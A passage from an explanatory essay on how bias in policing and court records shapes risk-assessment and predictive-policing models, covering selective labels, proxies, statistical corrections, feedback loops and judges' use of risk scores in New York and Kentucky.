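To see where the reversal comes from, suppose the two groups are identical. In each, 100 people look very suspicious, and 20 of them carry contraband. Another 300 look slightly suspicious, and 20 of them carry it. The remaining 600 carry nothing. In group B, police search only the 100 most suspicious people and find contraband on 20 per cent. In group A, they also search the next 300, and find contraband on 40 of the 400 people searched, or 10 per cent. The extra searches are unfair to the people in A who undergo them,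 but they also add 280 people without contraband to the training data for A, so the model rates A as lower risk than B.

Rambachan and Roth state this generally. Officers search someone when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

Y is 1 if the person carries contraband and 0 otherwise, so the left side is the probability of contraband given everything the officer knows. X stands for recorded facts, such as age and location, and U for things the officer sees but does not record, such as nervous behaviour. R is 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people, c is the cost of a search, and τ is the officers' bias. A larger τ means officers search African Americans on weaker suspicion.

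The designer of the model knows X and R but not U, and sees Y only for people whom police searched. Rambachan and Roth prove that as τ rises, the model's predicted risk for African Americans falls or stays the same, while its predictions for white people do not change. They call this bias reversal. They also prove the opposite for the other two rows of the table. If the model predicts the search itself, or counts unsearched people as clean, its predictions for African Americans rise or stay the same as officers become more biased.

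Reversal does not make the model accurate or fair. In the example, 4 per cent of each group carry contraband, so scores of 10 and 20 per cent are too high for both, and the error is now larger for group B. The theorem compares the model with one trained on the work of less biased officers, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether either is fair. By the same logic, a model trained on decisions that deliberately favoured a group could treat that group more harshly.

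The researchers illustrated the result with records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. The officers' stated reasons for each stop served as U and were hidden from the model. The researchers then deleted half of the searches in different ways to simulate more or less biased police forces. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained only on searches placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more. The simulation starts from people whom New York officers had searched, so it shows how the mechanism works on realistic data but does not measure what an unbiased force would have found.

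#### How far the result reaches

Bias reversal depends on all of its assumptions. Officers must see something relevant that is missing from the data, since otherwise the extra searches would not distort the model's predictions for people with the same recorded facts. Their bias must also be a willingness to search one group on weaker evidence. False stereotypes, or less accurate readings of one group's behaviour, might produce different results. Rambachan and Roth also assume that any recorded label is correct, which rules out planted evidence and every other form of label bias.

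This last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to bail. Judges who are too quick to detain one group will release only the members who look safest. Those members will do unusually well, so a model trained on them will underestimate the risk posed by the group as a whole, which is reversal. But the usual measure of failure on bail is a new arrest, and if police watch the same group more closely, label bias pushes the group's score back up. The two effects could cancel out, or either could be larger.

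The theorem therefore shows that biased data do not always produce biased predictions, but it does not show that any tool courts use is unbiased. In the search example, whether the predictions are biased depends on how the designer treated the people whom police never searched. A critic can learn more by asking about that choice, which someone could be required to disclose, than by asking whether the data are biased.

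### Why removing race does not settle the matter

The most common remedy is to hide race from the model. All four scores that Zilka and colleagues examined leave race out, and the gaps appeared anyway. Cofone argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that blocking information about a protected group will rarely protect that group, because other information acts as a proxy for what was blocked.

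In the earlier example of unequal arrests, suppose nine in ten members of the first group live in Northside and nine in ten members of the second live in Southside. The designer deletes group membership but keeps the district. Northside then has an arrest rate of 9.5 per cent and Southside one of 5.5 per cent. If the model scores people by district alone, the first group's average score is 9.1 per cent and the second's is 5.9 per cent. Deleting group membership therefore reduces the gap from 5 points to 3.2. The few people who live among the other group still get unfair scores, which now mostly reflect that group's arrest rate.

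Other features can stand in for poverty. Someone without a car or paid leave will have more trouble getting to a hearing, so a missed court date may reflect a lack of money as much as an attempt to escape justice. Yet missed court dates are also what a bail court wants to predict. Most useful features are likewise both relevant to the prediction and correlated with race or poverty, so a designer who deleted every correlated feature would have few useful ones left.

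Hiding race from a model can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Sandra Mayson, a law professor who once worked as a public defender in New Orleans, recalls that three past arrests meant very little for a Black man there, because police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things, but were a bad sign for a white man. A model without access to race must give both men's arrests the same weight, so it overestimates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. A model given their race could learn that the same record meant different things, provided that the label it was trained to predict was not distorted in the same way.

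Rambachan and Roth also find no simple rule for whether to hide race from a model when labels are selective. If the other features predict race perfectly, hiding it leaves the reversal unchanged. If they predict it only partly, hiding it can shift the gap between groups in either direction.

#### When a feature makes the model worse

Leaving out a feature sometimes helps, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues work out when. If the label is biased, an extra feature can improve a model's predictions of arrests while worsening its predictions of crime. Designers commonly give a model every fact they have, expecting it to ignore whatever is useless, which is sound practice if the label is right.

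Two people might each have two past arrests. One lives in a heavily policed district where half of all offences lead to arrest, and the other lives where only a quarter do. Their records suggest about four past offences for the first person and eight for the second. If people's behaviour tends to drift halfway back towards an average of six offences, the first person will commit about five in the next period and be arrested 2.5 times on average. The second will commit about seven and be arrested 1.75 times. A model that uses the district and predicts arrests correctly will rank the less active offender as the greater risk. A model that uses only past arrests will give both the same score, which is a smaller error because it doesn't reverse their order.

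Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that a model that is linear in a feature should leave that feature out if, with the other features held fixed, its correlation with the label and its correlation with the true outcome have opposite signs. Court records contain the label but not the true outcome, so only the first correlation can be calculated from them. The researchers used data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county but had to simulate later offending. Whether location improved the predictions depended on what they assumed about that offending.

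Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could test the idea properly only in medicine, where later diagnoses showed the true outcome. Courts have no equivalent record of who really offended. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care with models that predict medical spending, although the aim is to find those who will be most ill. Using a synthetic version of real patient data, the researchers compared a model with 150 features against one that left out past spending and demographic information. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

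### Criminal history as a store of earlier treatment

A defendant's criminal record is the feature a court would find hardest to give up and the one most exposed to earlier bias. A conviction requires someone to report or notice an offence, police to make an arrest, a prosecutor to press charges and a court to find guilt. Unequal treatment at any of these stages affects the record, and through it every later tool that counts convictions. If the model is also trained to predict arrests, unequal policing enters it twice, through past arrests that raise the score and through future arrests that seem to confirm it. If a high score then leads to closer supervision and so to more arrests, the result is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions produce the data from which it or its successor learns.

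Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, found a way to measure how much each input contributes. They compare Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning defendants who would all miss court or be rearrested if released, or who would all do neither. They call any remaining difference in average scores algorithmic discrimination. For a model that simply adds up weighted features, the difference is

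Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ

Γ is the gap in a feature between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and β is the weight the model gives the feature. Suppose Black defendants are 8 percentage points more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential, and a conviction adds 0.10 to the score. That feature alone adds 0.8 percentage points (8 × 0.10) to the average gap in scores. Some features can widen the gap while others narrow it, so their effects can cancel out.

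Arnold and colleagues used 567,687 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 to build a conventional model from twelve common features, such as age, the current charge and past convictions, but not race. Nearly all of the features raised Black defendants' scores. On average, Black defendants scored 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, a gap of about 8 per cent of the typical score. When the researchers predicted only missed court dates, which depend less directly on police patrols, the gap was 1.1 points.

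"Discrimination" is a strong word for this measure. Like the related error-rate tests that ProPublica applied to COMPAS, it can show a gap whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, even if every record is accurate. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that a model that passes their test will generally fail some other definition of fairness. They chose theirs because a judge who releases Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential at different rates risks breaking US anti-discrimination law. The 2.5-point gap is good evidence of an unequal burden, but it does not show how much of that burden began with biased police or prosecutors.

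### What statistical correction can do

The New York study also offers the best demonstration of how to correct for selective labels. Judges had detained 28 per cent of the defendants, and nobody could know how those people would have behaved if released. But New York assigns bail judges almost at random, and some release many more people than others do. If a judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would therefore be the true rate for the whole population. Arnold and colleagues had data on 265 judges, some of whom released 85 per cent or more of their defendants, and extended the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released.

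They then corrected the inputs. If Black defendants had a prior felony conviction 8 percentage points more often than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, the correction would subtract 0.08 from that feature for every Black defendant. Once every feature is corrected this way, none differs by race on average among people with equal potential, so no weighted sum of the features does either.

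The first step, accounting for detained defendants, cut the model's mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, by about 12.5 per cent but left the racial gap almost unchanged. The second step, correcting the inputs, removed the gap, and the finished model still had 12.1 per cent less error than the conventional one. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch". That is true in comparison with the conventional model, but the second step made the model slightly less accurate than it was after the first. Correcting the inputs also worked well with data on released defendants alone, so a jurisdiction without randomly assigned judges could still try it.

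These corrections do not address label bias. The New York model uses rearrest as its measure of misconduct, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the corrected model still counts the extra arrests as extra misconduct.

Arrest records alone are not enough to correct label bias, because the correction depends on the share of each group's offenders that police arrest. In the example with recorded rates of 10 and 5 per cent, if police arrest half of one group's offenders and a quarter of the other's, dividing by those shares gives an offending rate of 20 per cent for both. But the same records would appear if police arrested half of the offenders in both groups and the groups offended at rates of 20 and 10 per cent. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, and a statistician who chooses the wrong one will either leave a bias in place or create a new one.

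Arrest records don't show who actually offended, so that information has to come from another source. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for at least a small sample, or testing a model under a wide range of assumptions about it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) offers a partial correction that treats offending as an unobserved variable underlying arrests, but this also requires outside knowledge of how the two are related. Surveys can supply some of that knowledge for drug use. For violent crime, Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the bias in the police data they used cannot be corrected with those data alone.

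There is also a legal obstacle, because the software can adjust Black defendants' inputs only if it has data on race. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, deliberately treating people differently because of race, from disparate impact, harming one group more through a rule that looks neutral. Cofone describes the resulting paradox, in which a designer must ignore race to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. Arnold and colleagues say that the legal standing of their own models is unclear. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, however, argues that current law does not treat every race-conscious attempt to reduce bias as discrimination that needs special justification. A court system that used the New York method would take a legal risk that the makers of the cruder, race-blind tools avoid.

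### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson thinks that focusing on the algorithm misses the deeper problem, which is that all prediction assumes the future will resemble the past. If the recorded past contains more arrests of Black people, any competent forecast based on it will predict more arrests of Black people, whether software or a judge reading the file makes it. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror. Software and human intuition both reflect the same unequal past, though software reflects it more clearly.

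The right response to unequal predictions depends on why the past was unequal. If police practice has distorted the record, designers can look for a less distorted outcome to predict, such as arrest for a violent crime instead of any arrest. If no outcome is reliable, Mayson argues that courts should stop making the prediction. If racial groups did offend at different rates, perhaps because one has long been poor and segregated, no change to the data will remove the disparity without making the forecast less accurate. The resulting errors can harm Black communities too, since most violent crime involves a victim and an offender of the same race. Mayson takes no side on which explanation fits the arrest data, and accepts that it may sometimes be impossible to tell.

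The search example shows one way a model can mislead even when it reflects its data accurately. Group A had been through four times as many searches as group B, and the model trained on those searches rated A as the safer group. The data recorded only whether each search succeeded, so unfair treatment of A looked like evidence of A's innocence. People need to know how officials made court files before they can interpret a model trained on them.

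The argument still shifts some of the blame away from AI. A judge who treats a long list of prior arrests as a sign of danger inherits the bias of past policing without using any software, and banning the software would leave that list in the file. Software turns the weight given to each arrest into a number that is the same in every courtroom using the tool. An outsider with access to the formula and the data can then calculate how that weighting affects different groups. Arnold and colleagues could do this in New York because they had built the model themselves.

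## How a system's decisions shape its later data

Feedback loops are the most direct way for a system to worsen bias rather than just copy it. They can start once police or courts act on a model's output, because the new records then partly reflect that output.

If two districts have equal crime, police records might still show 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second by chance. Suppose the police send all their patrols each day to the district with more records, and each patrol day adds one record there. After 100 days, the first district has 111 records, while the second still has 10 because police never patrolled it. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 52 to 92 per cent, although every record is accurate.

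Real police forces don't send everyone to one place, and they learn about many crimes without patrolling. Researchers disagree mainly about how much of the effect remains under more realistic conditions.

### Oakland and the urn

The best-known study concerns predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, took an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor, and ran it on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm comes from earthquake research, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. It divides the city into squares, and its forecast for square r at time t is

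λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μᵣ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier recorded crimes in the square. The parameter θ sets how much each crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. The formula has no term for race or income, but its only input is recorded crime.

Lum and Isaac estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland without relying on police data, by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Their estimates showed widespread drug use, but drug arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city. When the researchers ran the algorithm for each day of 2011, it mostly flagged places that the police records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted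 policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal.

The results so far show label bias without a feedback loop. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those extra crimes to the data for the following days. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for the rest of the city then widened. Because Lum and Isaac chose the 20 per cent figure themselves, the simulation shows the direction of the feedback but not how strong it would have been in Oakland.

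*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the effect mathematically, using an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crime records in district A and black for those in district B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. On average, patrols are therefore proportional to records, which is a milder rule than always patrolling the district with more records.

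When the two districts have equal crime, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 11 red and 10 black balls, the final share averages 52 per cent and falls between 42 and 63 per cent about two-thirds of the time. The police never discover that the districts have equal crime, but neither district receives all the patrols.

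When a system allocates patrols by recorded crime, even a slight difference in crime rates can lead it to send nearly all patrols to one area. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B, B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 per cent. Patrols split equally between the two will find, on average, 11 crimes in B for every 10 in A. The system then sends more patrols to B, which makes B's lead in recorded crime larger than its lead in actual crime, and patrols shift towards B again.

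An urn that keeps every old ball changes slowly, so the eventual result can take a long time to appear. Change is faster when old records are dropped. If police set each year's patrols only by the previous year's records, B's share would rise from 50 per cent to 72 per cent after ten years and 92 per cent after 25.

The researchers also simulated an urn with limited memory, using Lum and Isaac's data. They started with the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. When the simulation counted only crimes that patrols discovered, all patrols ended up going to that district.

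Their correction is to discard some records. If police spend 90 per cent of their time in A, the system discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, 90 patrols in A and 10 in B then add the same number of records on average, since 90 × 0.1 equals 10 × 0.9. Survey statisticians use a similar method when some people are more likely than others to end up in a sample. A city could filter the data before they enter the software, so it would not need access to the vendor's code. In simulations with this correction, the urn settled near the right allocation, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it.

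The correction assumes that an officer's chance of finding a crime reflects how much crime there is. If officers search people more aggressively in one district, discarding records in proportion to patrol time will not correct for that.

### How much public reports help

A burglary victim who calls the police creates a record whether or not a patrol was nearby. In a simplified account of how crime statistics arise, *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes around 80 per cent of crime reports to victims or witnesses and about 6 per cent to police on the scene.

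Ensign and colleagues included public reports of crime in a second version of the urn and found that they reduce the error without removing it. Under their formula, if the system gives equal weight to public reports and police discoveries, the busiest Oakland district ends up with about 60 per cent of patrols, compared with 100 per cent when the system uses police discoveries alone. The correct share is 56.7 per cent. If police discoveries make up only 7 per cent of the weight, the error falls to about 0.2 percentage points. But the formula assumes that the public reports crime equally well everywhere, and when the researchers simulated PredPol's own algorithm, it still seemed vulnerable to a runaway loop even with many public reports.

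The type of crime therefore matters. Drug deals rarely have a victim who calls the police, so Oakland's drug records were close to a worst case. PredPol objected that it used neither drug offences nor arrests to make its forecasts. The Markup (2021), an American news site, also pointed out that the Oakland study did not involve actual PredPol predictions. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the researchers had chosen drug crime because health surveys measure it independently, and that public reports can be unrepresentative too. In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) added that a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crime among the company's predictions in emails with San Francisco's police. This makes the choice of drug crime less artificial, but the Oakland result is still not an estimate for burglary.

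Lum's point about public reports has some support. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often victims in each district go to the police. Predicted hot spots shifted from high-crime districts where few victims reported to districts where more did. Relying on public reports can therefore weaken the feedback loop and still send patrols to the wrong places. Some districts would get too few police, which is also unfair to the people who live there.

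#### Evidence from real patrols and real officers

A randomised trial in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013 tested the software in the field. Officers received maps of target areas drawn by the algorithm on some days and by police analysts on others, without knowing which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the shares of arrests involving Black, Latino and white people between algorithm days and analyst days. There were roughly twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

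Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, although random assignment makes it harder for that interest to influence the result. A bigger limitation is that the trial was not designed to detect a feedback loop. The forecasts used reported burglaries and car crime, the kind of data least vulnerable to such a loop, and the longest of the three local experiments ran for under eight months. The analysts and the algorithm also took turns in the same districts. If patrols were slowly distorting the shared crime records, both sets of maps could have shifted in the same way, and comparing them would not have revealed the distortion.

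Maps drawn by analysts can also produce feedback loops. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol's method with ordinary hot spots policing, which sends officers wherever recent crimes were densest. The researchers simulated 300 days under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. PredPol's method was usually more accurate and, on average, fairer between Black and white neighbourhoods. But its allocation among individual neighbourhoods became less equal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for hot spots policing based on the latest month of data.

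The direction of the racial bias also varied. PredPol's patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods with records of aggravated assault, and mostly towards white ones with records of all crimes. A loop magnifies whatever disparity the data contain, and that disparity need not disadvantage the group that police have historically treated worst. However, the Baltimore simulation treats the city's crime database as complete and ignores deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, officers have less to record, which should weaken the loop.

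Police officers can make the same mistake without software. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, describes an experiment with 182 captains of Colombia's national police. The captains saw how many crimes residents had reported in two fictitious neighbourhoods, could look up what share of crimes residents reported in each, and had to say which had more crime. They were right 77 per cent of the time when the raw reports pointed to the correct answer, but only 41 per cent when they had to adjust for reporting rates. In a version where one group of neighbourhoods started with higher reporting and the captains' own choices affected later reporting, 37 per cent kept overestimating crime in the same places. Software that made the adjustment for them did not help on average, because the captains who most needed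 it overrode its advice.

The Colombian experiment used real officers but an invented task, and the runaway patrols in Oakland and Baltimore happened only in simulations. Together, these studies are strong evidence that a loop *can* form where police mostly record what they find themselves, but much weaker evidence that one can form for crimes that victims report.

### From a score to a conviction

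Arrests feed into risk scores, so courts inherit whatever the police loop produces. Courts can also create their own loop. A defendant gets a high score and the judge orders detention. People in jail have a strong reason to accept a plea deal, especially if it gets them out sooner than waiting for trial. A guilty plea leads to a conviction, which raises the person's score if they are arrested again. This can happen even if the tool is never retrained, because the person's record changes while the formula stays the same.

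There is good evidence that pretrial detention makes conviction more likely. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) studied defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, where courts assign bail judges almost at random, as in New York. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, release after the bail hearing lowered the chance of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points, mainly because the chance of a guilty plea fell by 10.8 points. Detention had no net effect on future crime, but it reduced formal employment.

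Stevenson's *Distortion of Justice* (2016) used a similar method in Philadelphia and found a smaller effect. Detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 50 per cent. Almost all of the increase came from people who pleaded guilty but would otherwise have been acquitted, entered a diversion programme or had their charges dropped.

Suppose 1,000 defendants score just above a cut-off for detention and 1,000 similar defendants score just below it. If judges follow the scores, Dobbie and colleagues' estimate implies about 140 more convictions in the detained group. If the tool adds 10 percentage points for a past conviction, each of those 140 people would score 10 points higher at their next arrest, raising the group's average by 1.4 points. Two people who were almost identical at the first hearing could then have scores about 10 points apart at the second.

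Some of the 140 may well be guilty, and some guilty people in the released group will have escaped conviction. Even without false convictions, the loop occurs if detention makes conviction more likely for the same conduct, because the court's earlier decision will later look like a fact about the defendant.

Researchers have directly observed only part of this chain. Both studies measured the effects of detention by judges, but neither isolated detentions prompted by a risk score or followed defendants to their next risk assessment. The last step, from a conviction to a higher score, follows automatically if the tool counts convictions. The first step, from a score to detention, depends on how closely judges follow the scores. If they mostly ignore them, the tool adds little to a cycle that existed before it.

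Detention also means that future models have outcome labels for only some defendants. If a tool overrates the risk of some group and judges detain all its members, the error can persist without growing, because the data never include the evidence against it. Ensign and colleagues suspect that tools for predicting reoffending have this problem.

### Predictions that outlive a reform

A tool can also go wrong when the court has changed since the tool's data were collected. In the five years before Koepke and Robinson reviewed American bail reform in *Danger Ahead*, legislators in all fifty states changed their pretrial systems. Many places introduced risk assessment tools as part of these changes. Koepke and Robinson use the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that rely on data from the old system and therefore miss the benefits of the new one.

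Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants with a certain profile used to miss court. The county starts sending text message reminders, and the number falls to 20. A tool trained on the old records still reports a risk of 30 per cent. If judges detain everyone above 25 per cent, they will keep detaining people whose real risk is now 20 per cent. Because these defendants are detained, the county collects no new data showing that their risk has fallen.

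The county could correct stale data by releasing some of these defendants, recording what happens and retraining the tool, so stale data alone do not create a feedback loop. But here detention prevents the county from collecting new outcomes, and the two problems reinforce each other. Even a scheduled update then leaves the old prediction in place, because the new data include no recent cases that could correct it.

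Outdated data can also make a tool underestimate risk. If a county closed its bus routes to the courthouse, a tool trained on earlier records would predict too few missed appearances. Koepke and Robinson are concerned specifically with reforms that reduce risk. The size of the resulting error depends on how much a reform changes behaviour and how old the training data are. If a reform mainly helped the poorest defendants, the old tool would be most wrong about them.

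### Rulings that a model drafted

Language models could create a feedback loop in the law. The American Arbitration Association already offers awards drafted by AI. If developers later train models on such texts, they will use earlier machine output as examples of legal judgment.

This could narrow the law. Suppose judges accept a tenant's plea of hardship 30 per cent of the time in a certain kind of close case. A court then adopts a model that always drafts the more common outcome, so every draft rejects the plea. Judges still disagree with the draft in 30 per cent of cases, but under time pressure they rewrite only a third of those drafts, so the new rulings accept the plea 10 per cent of the time. A later model trained on those rulings has fewer examples of successful pleas to learn from, and tenants' lawyers have fewer to cite.

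The judges in this example have not changed their minds, but in a fifth of the cases they signed a ruling they would not have written, and each signature counts as agreement in the record. A critic who argued that courts had become too harsh on tenants would face recent decisions that seemed to show a settled view. Bias would then be both more common and harder to criticise, as the entrenchment argument predicts.

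The drift would not occur if the model drafted acceptances in the right 30 per cent of cases, or if judges rewrote every draft they disagreed with. The example is a prediction based on how training works, not on data from any court. To test it, researchers would need to identify which rulings in a training set began as AI drafts, then compare a model trained on all the rulings with one trained only on those that judges wrote themselves.

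Ensign and colleagues' correction for patrol data suggests a remedy of giving less weight to records the system helped to produce. Police can do this because they know where they sent their patrols. A court could do the same only if it marked every ruling that began as an AI draft. If it also kept the original drafts, anyone with access to them could count how often judges had changed the outcome.

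## What happened when courts used risk scores

A biased score affects people only when someone acts on it, and in most courts that person is a judge who is free to ignore it. So Premise 2 of the entrenchment argument, that a system relying on biased records will recreate or worsen their bias, depends on how judges respond to the scores as well as on how the model learned.

Researchers who study courts that use risk assessment tools measure three things that are easy to confuse. Bias in the score is the unfair disparity that would result if judges followed the tool every time. Bias in how judges use the score means they follow the same score more readily for one group than for another. The net change is the disparity after a court adopted the tool minus the disparity before.

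Suppose judges used to release 70 per cent of white defendants and 60 per cent of Black defendants. A new tool recommends releasing 75 per cent of white defendants and 70 per cent of Black defendants. Judges accept almost all the recommendations for white defendants but reject many for Black defendants, so they release 75 per cent of white defendants and 62 per cent of Black defendants. The gap in the tool's recommendations is 5 points, but the gap in actual releases has grown from 10 points to 13. Someone who audited only the recommendations would wrongly conclude that the tool had reduced the disparity.

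### New York: a simulation with no overrides

The most optimistic figures come from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). It used about 555,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 to estimate how an algorithm would have performed in the judges' place. The researchers trained the algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court, the only risk that New York law told bail judges to consider.

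To get around the selective-labels problem, the researchers started with the most lenient judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter colleague releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm selects the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for detention. The researchers know from court records how all 90 behaved, so they can count missed hearings among the remaining 80 and compare that count with the one for the stricter judge's 80. The comparison is fair because New York assigns bail judges almost at random.

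The algorithm would have cut missed hearings by up to 24.7 per cent while detaining as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, New York could have detained up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed hearings. Ranking defendants purely by risk would have raised the Black share of detainees from about 57 to 60 per cent. But if release rates were required to be equal for every racial group, the algorithm would still have cut missed hearings by about 23 per cent, nearly as much as without that requirement.

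All of this assumes that the court does whatever the algorithm recommends. The simulation compares judges working alone with an algorithm working alone, whereas in a real bail reform the judges receive the algorithm's output.

### Kentucky: one recommendation, unequal effects

From June 2011, a Kentucky law, House Bill 463, recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The risk score came from a checklist that gave points for things like a past failure to appear in court or a pending case. A court officer phoned the judge and reported whether the defendant was low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The judge usually decided within minutes and could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

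The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law made risk assessment mandatory. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018), which examined more than a million Kentucky cases, found that this increase faded as judges drifted back towards their old habits. The share of defendants who left jail before trial rose only slightly, since many people who would once have paid for their release now got it free. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased.

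The effects also differed by race. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares bail decisions before and after the law in 119,427 cases with white defendants and 22,662 with Black defendants. High-risk cases, to which the recommendation did not apply, served as the control group. Before the law, judges granted bail without money to 31 per cent of white defendants and 30 per cent of Black defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The disparity appeared even between defendants with the same score.

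Albright's figures show that most of the racial disparity in who got bail without money came from the way judges departed from the recommendation. Black defendants had higher risk scores on average (6.4 against 5.3), mainly because they had more missed court dates, prior felonies and violent convictions. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get bail without money. In practice they were 9.3 percentage points less likely.

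Even the 3.3-point disparity depended on a political choice about where to set the cut-off. Legislators set it at 14, which made about 90 per cent of defendants eligible for lenient treatment. White defendants were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be classed as low-risk, so a law that recommended release only for that category would have tripled the disparity in recommendations. An audit of the predictions alone would miss this effect because the scores would be the same under either law.

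#### Differences between judges

Risk-score recommendations affected Black and white defendants in Kentucky differently mostly because judges varied in how they responded to them, though some judges may also have trusted white defendants more than Black defendants with the same score. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everyone.

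A hypothetical state with two judges shows how this works. One judge hears the cases of 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and the other hears those of 100 white and 900 Black defendants. Both grant lenient bail to 30 per cent of each group. In response to a new recommendation, the first judge raises the rate to 50 per cent for both groups, while the second ignores the recommendation. Across the state, 48 per cent of white defendants now get lenient bail, compared with 32 per cent of Black defendants, although neither judge treats the two groups differently.

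In Kentucky, judges with a larger share of Black defendants in their caseloads responded less to the recommendation. The average response was about 15 points, and it was about 4 points smaller for a judge whose caseload had a Black share 10 percentage points higher. Albright found that judges' experience, elections and local crime rates did not explain this pattern. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis distinguished rural counties from urban ones, so the difference may have as much to do with busy city courts as with race.

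Other reasons for caution are that the scoring method changed in March 2011, leaving less than three months of comparable data from before the law, and that Stevenson found no change in racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional trends. Stevenson's result fits Albright's explanation that the disparity arose from differences between regions, but a regional disparity can still harm defendants.

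### How a recommendation protects a judge

Kentucky judges could consult the risk levels before 2011, so the recommendation may have given them no new information. It still changed their decisions, and Albright's explanation is that it changed who would take the blame.

In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

P(d) × c(d) < P(m) × c(m)

P(d) is the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and c(d) is the harm to the judge from detaining someone. P(m) is the probability that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or commit a new offence, and c(m) is the harm to the judge's reputation if that happens. If P(d) is 0.5, c(d) is 1, P(m) is 0.2 and c(m) is 4, the expected harm to the judge is 0.5 with money bail and 0.8 with release, so the judge requires money. If a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame, c(m) might fall to 2. The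 expected harm from release would then be 0.4, and the judge would choose it, although the defendant's risk has not changed.

To test this, Albright (2025), in a revised version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants with a score of 13, who qualified for the recommendation, with those scoring 14, who did not. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to grant lenient bail to defendants scoring 13. Afterwards they were 12.7 points more likely, an increase of 6.2 points. The law also made discussing the risk level compulsory, and Albright estimates that judges had previously ignored it in about a fifth of cases. Allowing for that, the estimated effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent more lenient decisions in these borderline cases.

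The pattern also held where judges could have learned almost nothing new from the score. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

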